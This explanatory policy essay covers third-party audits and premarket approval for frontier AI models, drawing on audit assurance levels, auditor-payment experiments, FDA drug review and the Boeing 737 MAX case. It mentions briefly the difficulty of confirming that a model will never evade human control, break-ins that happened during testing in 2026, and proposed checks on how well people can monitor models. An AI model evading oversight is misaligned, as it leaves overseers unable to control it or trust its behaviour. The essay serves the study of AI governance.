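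Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. At the first, which they describe as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. An audit can go out of date within days if the company changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid.

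Confirming that a filter is switched on is much easier than confirming that a model will never evade human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before there is much to audit. There are no settled ways to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for someone else to prove false. If Cotra is right, an early audit could confirm that a company had followed its safety plan carefully even if the plan was poor.

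Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring similar payment arrangements for AI, along with waiting periods before auditors can take jobs at companies they have audited.

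Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. They have until 31 December 2026 to do so and to set up internal safety teams, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September.

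The companies could therefore choose their auditors a month before there are minimum standards for the auditors to apply. Choosing early may be reasonable, because auditors need time to learn how each company works, but it also lets the companies pick whoever seems easiest to satisfy. The accord is not premarket approval, since a voluntary promise to hire an auditor does not give the auditor power to stop a release.

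### The costs of requiring approval

Delay is the most obvious drawback of premarket approval. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics pointed out that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody can identify all the patients whom a missing drug would have saved.

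Review delays would be a bigger problem for frontier models than for drugs. The FDA normally aims to finish reviewing a new drug in about ten months. If AI reviews took as long, a developer that produced a new model every three months would have three or four waiting at once. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices that contain AI by letting companies get approval in advance for a plan describing which changes they will make and how they will test them. They can then make those changes without a new application. An AI regulator could allow routine updates in the same way and save full reviews for models with significantly greater abilities.

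Delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to wait too. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed limits on ability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model. It left open where the limit should be and how a developer would pass the check, which are the hardest parts of an approval rule to write.

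Approval can also keep out new companies. A $5 million review adds 5 percent to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but 50 percent to one that took $10 million. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application, and can waive the fee for a small company's first one. An AI law could do the same, or it could exempt smaller models, though an exemption would let a small but very capable model avoid review.

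Approval might even make it harder for victims to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a heart catheter blocked an injured patient's state-law claims that its design was unsafe. Congress could prevent this by specifying that approval of an AI model does not protect the developer from lawsuits.

Approval at release would also come too late for some dangers. The break-ins of 2026, for example, happened during testing. To address incidents like these, a law would have to require a safety case before the riskiest tests or training runs, as OpenAI's guidelines do. It would probably also have to limit how a company could use a new model internally while the regulator reviewed it.

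The regulator would also depend on the developer's data. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected activation of a new flight-control system in about four seconds. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. In 2020, after two crashes involving the system had killed 346 people, a House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about the test.

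An AI regulator could depend less on the developer's account by running some of the tests itself and reading the original logs instead of a summary. It could also require executives to sign a statement that they have disclosed every unfavourable result, and penalise them if it is false. This requirement would be cheap and would work even where nobody yet agrees on how to measure the risk.
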